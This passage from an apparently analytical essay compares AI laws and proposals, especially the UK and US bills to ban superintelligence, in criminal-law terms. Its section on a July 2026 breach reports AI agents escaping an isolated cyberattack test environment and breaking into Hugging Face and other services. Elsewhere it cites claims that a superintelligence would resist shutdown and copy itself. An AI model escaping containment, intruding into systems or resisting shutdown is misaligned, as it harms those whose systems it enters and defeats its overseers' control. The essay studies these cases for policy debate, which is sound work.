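The federal government doesn't require approval for new models either. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can perform cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

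The order classifies models by hazard, but the classification has very little effect. Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also calls for rural hospitals and local utilities to get help from covered models where appropriate, so it treats the same ability as both a danger and a defence.

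The order relies on criminal law to deal with people who misuse AI. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. Under this policy, the government would prosecute the gang that attacked the hospital and ask the developer to cooperate. This is consistent with Simester and von Hirsch's view that adults are responsible for their own crimes, but it does nothing about a gang that American police can't reach.

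Section 3(c) limits how officials may read the order itself, but Congress could still create a licence or a ban by statute.

### Canada's harm trigger and the British proposals

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is the clearest example of a national AI bill that made an offence depend on actual harm. The government introduced it in 2022 as part of a larger bill, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. One offence would have applied to anyone who made an AI system available knowing that its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or who was reckless about whether it was. It would have applied only if using the system did cause such harm or damage. An individual could have faced almost five years in prison, and a company a fine of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was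 higher.

Suppose two developers each sell the flaw-finding model to anyone who pays, knowing that an attack on a hospital is likely. The first developer's customer carries out an attack that kills patients, while the second's attack fails because the hospital had installed the repair that morning. Only the first developer would have committed the offence, although both behaved in the same way and the second was just luckier. By contrast, Duff and Marshall's driver is guilty of dangerous driving even though the road was empty.

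Requiring proof that harm occurred is easier to defend when the penalty is prison. It prevents prosecutors from jailing someone based on a forecast, and the public is still protected if another rule can stop the danger first. Under the Canadian bill, a minister could have ordered a company to stop using or supplying a "high-impact" system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill therefore allowed a system to be stopped because of a risk, but required harm before the person behind it could be punished. American courts similarly allow an injunction for a risk but require an injury for damages. The bill's weakness was the word "imminent", which might not have covered an epidemic with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year.

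The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a general AI law in September 2026. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, UK laws apply to AI mainly when someone deploys it. Regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block one that poses an unacceptable risk. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily.

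The committee proposed prohibiting some uses outright because they are incompatible with human rights, possibly including subliminal techniques and inappropriate uses of profiling or biometric data. It would require prior approval for other systems with a high risk of harming human rights. The committee calls its whole approach risk-based, but the outright bans don't require an authority to estimate risk, because the committee considers those uses a violation of rights whatever their results. The same reasoning is the best support for the EU's ban on face scraping.

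The committee's proposal calls for a public consultation on which uses to ban, so it isn't yet clear whether a regulator would have to prove significant harm from subliminal techniques, as the EU requires. Prior approval would work as a licence and could put the burden of proof on the developer, which no American state has done for frontier models. The committee can only recommend a bill, and the government doesn't have to introduce one.

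| Law or proposal | Act forbidden | Harm or risk trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 5, manipulation and vulnerability | Supplying or using the system | Risk: significant harm caused or reasonably likely | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU Article 5, social scoring | Supplying or using the system | Neither: detrimental treatment, which the guidelines extend to treatment that has not yet happened | Same |
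| EU Article 5, face scraping and emotion inference | Supplying or using the system | Neither: the practice is enough | Same |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Releasing or using a model | Risk: unreasonable risk of mass casualties or, in some cases, $500 million of damage | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat |
| California SB 53 | Breaking disclosure rules or one's own framework | Neither for release; catastrophic risk decides what to disclose | Up to $1 million |
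| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Deploying a model | Risk: unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developing, deploying or operating a model without a disclosure statement | Neither: missing paperwork is enough | $1,000 a day |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Breaking one's own framework | Neither, unless the framework sets a trigger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
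| Illinois SB 315 | The same two acts as in New York, and skipping an audit | Neither | The same as in New York |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing new | None for release; existing crimes for users | None for developers |
| Canada's AI and Data Act (lapsed 2025), offence | Making a system available, knowing that serious harm is likely or being reckless about it | Harm: the harm must happen | Almost five years in prison; C$25 million or 5% of revenue for companies |
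| Canada's AI and Data Act (lapsed 2025), ministerial order | Continuing to use or supply a system after the order | Risk: serious risk of imminent harm | Penalties for disobeying the order |
| UK Joint Committee's proposals (2026) | Some uses outright; high-risk systems without approval | Incompatibility with rights; high risk to rights | For the proposed regulator to enforce; no amounts yet |

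## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence and the capabilities leading to it

No law in the EU, the UK or the US makes a developer get permission before building an AI system that could overpower a government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

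The scientific condition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the system, as a strong precautionary principle would, but only for this technology. This condition would be hard to meet because nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence to test its safety. Scientists would have to reach agreement from theory and tests of weaker systems. The public condition could keep the prohibition in place even after the scientists were satisfied. If voters opposed lifting it only because they feared for their jobs, the ban would be protecting them from competition, which Feinberg would not count as a harm. A better defence of the public condition is that some risk would remain whatever the scientists concluded, and the people exposed to it should have a say.

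The statement has no penalties and no definition that a court could easily apply. Two bills from September 2026 include penalties and such a definition, but they leave out the statement's conditions. The American ban would be permanent, and the British draft has no procedure for lifting the prohibition, so anyone with a safe design would have to persuade a later legislature to change the law.

### The offences in the UK bill

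The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section 3 of ControlAI's May 2026 draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The September bill's definition, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". This should make no difference, since British statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural.

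The definition depends on a hazard and doesn't mention intelligence. It could therefore exclude a system that outdoes every living mathematician but cover a much narrower one that is good enough at disabling defence networks. Its verbs also vary in strength, since "circumvent" is weaker than "neutralise". No present system could neutralise the army, but criminals routinely circumvent the police. If a gang used the flaw-finding model to close 1,000 hospitals without getting caught, a prosecutor could at least argue that the model met the definition.

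Section 7 makes it a crime to engage intentionally in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" such a system, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Much of the bill's reach comes from the word "facilitate". It includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill", and the home secretary would have to specify at least four of these skills:

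| Precursor skill | What the system can do | Ordinary product that might have the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Get into computer systems without authorisation | A tool that tests a hospital's security by trying to break in |
| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into seriously harmful actions | A very persuasive companion chatbot |
| Acquiring money | Obtain or control enough money, credit or income to buy services or staff | An agent that runs an online shop and buys its own advertising |
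| Developing high-risk technology | Design, make or buy things that seriously endanger the public, including weapons and some vehicles | A program that designs large drones |

Under the bill, a system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it independently. Section 5(4) counts a system as independent even when the person's part is "limited to providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system". The flaw-finding model writes instructions for a person to follow, but it arguably still meets this test if a gang member just types in whatever commands it gives him.

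Recklessness requires a substantial risk that the activities could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. The person must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. A court would presume the substantial risk if the activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or were materially connected with one. "Material" means that an expert would consider the increase in ability meaningful. A company that retrained its debt chatbot and found that the chatbot could now talk people into ruinous decisions might therefore trigger the presumption by accident, though it would still have a defence if it had behaved reasonably.

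That defence would be weaker if the company had ignored the precautions that the home secretary would have to prescribe, such as filtering hacking manuals out of the training data. A breach connected with the risk would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Section 7(3) would prevent someone charged with the intentional offence from arguing in her defence that she meant to produce benefits, that she followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a sideline to other research. It would not apply to the reckless offence. For that offence, the court would have to consider extra precautions, but only so far as they were meant to prevent a superintelligence from being developed. These would include keeping dangerous skills out of a model, but not containing the model more securely.

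The maximum sentence for any of these offences would be life in prison, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Judges would have to consider steps taken to limit the risk when sentencing, so following a voluntary safety code might shorten the term even if it was no defence at trial. The same penalties would apply to intentionally pursuing automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work to improve AI. A laboratory could stay within the law by having a person approve the aims and methods before each material stage.

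Other parts of the draft are milder. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each uses and, where known, what they use it for, which is close to Mill's register of poison sales. The home secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months if a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. She would first have to consider how severe and imminent the risk was, and whether a less restrictive measure would do. She could give the order even if nobody had broken the law, and only people who disobeyed it could go to prison.

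Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to back it. The government refused, but it was still exploring narrower action on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, though Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of going much further.

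### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to cover AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that this included chatbots already on sale. The definition had changed by the time of their announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It now required that a system exceed human performance across most domains, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

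Meeting either test is enough, and the performance test doesn't mention danger. A system that did most mental work better than people but always obeyed them would be illegal under the US bill but legal under the British definition. The bill's supporters would answer that nobody could be sure it would always obey. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill forbids developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence, and restricts systems with some of the dangerous capabilities that lead to one. The sponsors' examples of these include resisting shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, developing biochemical weapons and replacing humans in AI research.

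The bill's temporary pause would affect many more systems. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the pause in the House bill generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. This is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take nine times as many operations as the bill's threshold. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but only to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties.

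During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Unless the bill makes an exception for safety work, a company could not retrain its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more often. The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to release advanced systems.

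Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. However, superintelligence is harder to define than a nuclear weapon, and a company is more likely to build it by accident, for example while improving a product for hospitals.

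Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Senate sent its version to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House sent its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

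| | UK bill (May 2026 draft) | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system a superintelligence | It can seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities | It exceeds humans in most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Steps towards it | Crimes to improve precursor skills or pursue automated AI research | Restrictions on dangerous capabilities; a pause at 10²⁵ operations |
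| State of mind for the heaviest penalties | Intention, or recklessness for development | Recklessness |
| Maximum prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Proof of injury | Not required | Not required |

### Punishing a risk of a risk

Under the British draft bill, a company that trains an agent to test hospitals' networks by breaking into them could be guilty of the intentional offence, because it set out to improve a precursor skill. This would be so even if the company had hurt nobody and did not want to build a superintelligence. The harm that the bill is meant to prevent would follow only if the improvement helped someone build a superintelligence, people then lost control of it, and it did enormous damage.

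Invented figures show how uncertain this chain is. Suppose the company's work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of determining whether anyone builds a superintelligence, people would lose control of such a system in one case out of five, and half of those cases would cause £20 trillion in damage. The overall chance of that damage is 1 in 100,000 and the expected harm is £200 million, which could easily be more than the agent is worth. If the first chance is 1 in 1,000,000 instead, the expected harm is £2 million, and a court could not use a laboratory trial to determine which estimate is right.

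A man who drives round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road creates a risk of harm, whereas the Leeds company creates a risk that somebody else will create one. Ordinary endangerment offences rarely reach that far. The preparation offence in the Terrorism Act does, but it requires an intention to commit terrorism or help with it. The British draft is similarly broad but does not require a guilty purpose. It would therefore be hard to justify to Simester and von Hirsch, who require the accused to have joined in the later wrong, or to Husak, who requires her to be culpable for the risk of harm itself.

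The presumption of substantial risk makes this harder to defend because it assumes a connection between improved capabilities and the risk of superintelligence that prosecutors would otherwise have to prove. An alcohol limit for drivers is a similar shortcut, but legislators can set it using records of thousands of crashes. They have no such records showing how much an AI system must improve at hacking or making money before the risk of superintelligence becomes substantial.

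Supporters have a good argument for treating small steps as a collective problem. A thousand companies could each make a modest improvement to the same skills, until somebody combined them into a system that none of the others had wanted. Each company could truthfully say that its own contribution hardly mattered. The law can reasonably bind all of them, just as it can bind everyone who dumps rubbish in a river. But the usual penalty for dumping one bag is a fine, and a life sentence for one modest improvement would punish a single company for harm that all of them contributed to.

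Supporters mainly answer that the law can't wait. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that once a superintelligent AI built by anything like today's methods exists, nobody will control it, because it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. The usual objection to punishing conduct remote from harm assumes that the police can intervene later, when the danger is clearer. If Sobel is right, the last chance to intervene comes before a superintelligence exists. The damage could also be irreversible, which removes the main reason to wait for more evidence.

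There is a precedent for making rules before a technology exists. In a House of Lords debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, one speaker recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not keep human embryos in the laboratory for longer than 14 days. No laboratory could keep them alive that long at the time. The rule worked partly because counting days is easy, whereas an AI laboratory has no similarly simple way to measure how close its model is to being able to subvert the police.

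The last chance to intervene also may not come as early as the Leeds company's work. If AI systems improve gradually, officials could inspect them along the way and stop the most dangerous projects, and the British draft's emergency orders depend on their being able to do so. If abilities might jump suddenly, or developers might hide them, those orders could come too late, and there is more reason for earlier rules. Even then, the draft contains a more proportionate early rule, under which a developer who ignored the prescribed training precautions would commit a separate offence punishable by a fine, whether or not any skill had improved. This would be much closer to punishing a driver for exceeding the alcohol limit.

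If Sobel's premise about control is correct, supporters therefore have a strong argument for banning superintelligence itself and for a power to stop projects that are approaching it. To justify life imprisonment for improving a precursor skill, they must also argue that fines, inspections and emergency orders would all fail.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later found that they had also accessed four other services. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents escaped.

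AI systems have already broken into other people's computers by themselves, so the risk is not speculative. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites one such incident involving OpenAI as a reason for the bill and points out that the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches by their own models.

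The breach also weakens the case for exempting developers who carefully secure their systems. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents. No outsider stole them or gave them a target, so the breach is closer to Duff and Marshall's idea of direct danger than to leaving a gun in a parked car, where a thief might find it.

Opponents of a ban can read the same events as a security failure. On this view, OpenAI needed better barriers and closer monitoring, which should be required. The other companies' cases fit this view even better. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic's models seem to have reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, not because they tried to escape. Meta blamed a testing misconfiguration.

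These readings are compatible, which limits how much the breach can prove. Suppose such an incident had an 80% chance of happening if advanced AI is inherently uncontrollable, and a 60% chance if companies were merely careless. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the first a 57% probability. The breach is much stronger evidence that AI companies' precautions were inadequate than that no precautions could be adequate.

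The July breach also doesn't show that intervention comes too late once a system has escaped. The agents were not a superintelligence by either bill's definition, and OpenAI contained them. A supporter of prohibition can fairly reply that more capable agents might have used those two weeks to copy themselves elsewhere. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a narrower, bipartisan bill, unveiled days after OpenAI's disclosure, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off models it considered too dangerous. This power would have helped in July only if someone had noticed the breach, so the bill would also require companies to report incidents.

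### Definitions, existing law, benefits and foreign competition

Critics can object that both bills define what they prohibit too vaguely. Someone facing life in prison should be able to find out in advance whether her work is legal, and it would be hard to tell her when a system can "circumvent" the police or exceeds humans in "most domains". Nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. Supporters have not settled on one wording either. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal, which Sobel also defended, covering systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system had to be able to do all three. Under the September definition, circumventing the police could be enough if it seriously damaged national security.

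The law uses vague standards for serious crimes. Juries decide whether driving was dangerous without a numerical definition, but most jurors know what ordinary driving looks like. Vagueness is less of a problem when the sanction is an order to stop, because a developer who receives an emergency direction learns what she has to do before anyone can punish her for not doing it.

The British government objects that the law already covers AI. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd accepts that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but replies that a range of existing rules apply. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons that regulations apply to AI systems "at the point of use". Regulating at that point is reasonable for a debt chatbot or a nudification app, but works poorly for a system that may do its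 damage during development, as OpenAI's agents did. Ordinary computer crime law doesn't easily cover such damage either, because it usually requires a person who meant to break in.

The bills could also block valuable products. Sobel told the Commons that AI promised "vast benefits" for science and medicine, but that nobody could use superintelligence as a tool. That distinction holds for a system that can't be controlled, but not for the precursor skills, which are useful well below that level. Hospitals want an agent that finds the holes in their networks before criminals do, and shopkeepers might like one that handles their advertising. Because the draft excludes benefits as a defence, protection for such agents would depend on how narrowly courts read the word "material" and on whom prosecutors chose to charge. The American pause would stop work on large models whether or not they had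 any dangerous skill.

A ban in one country may also just move the work elsewhere. The British offences apply only to activities carried out at least partly in the UK or directed from there, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Critics of the American bill worry that it would give foreign rivals the lead. Suppose the developers in each of five countries independently have a 10% chance of building an uncontrollable system this decade. The chance that at least one country's developers do so is 41%, falling to 34% if one country stops. But if that country's researchers and investors move to the other four and raise each one's chance to 12%, the total is 40%, so the ban reduces the risk by only about one percentage point.

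Supporters can answer the part of this argument about winning a race. A superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so building it first brings no advantage. Sobel calls such a system "a threat actor in its own right". But this reply depends on control being impossible. A government that thinks its rivals might control a superintelligence and use it has a reason to keep trying to build one, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

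Both bills would therefore commit their governments to seeking an international agreement, and the British draft would require at least two ministerial meetings a year on it. In the Lords debate, the speaker pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of the world's countries have ratified. But armies had found chemical weapons only moderately useful, whereas many governments expect large economic gains from AI. An agreement would also need inspectors who could tell a prohibited training run from a permitted one, which again raises the problem of defining what is prohibited.
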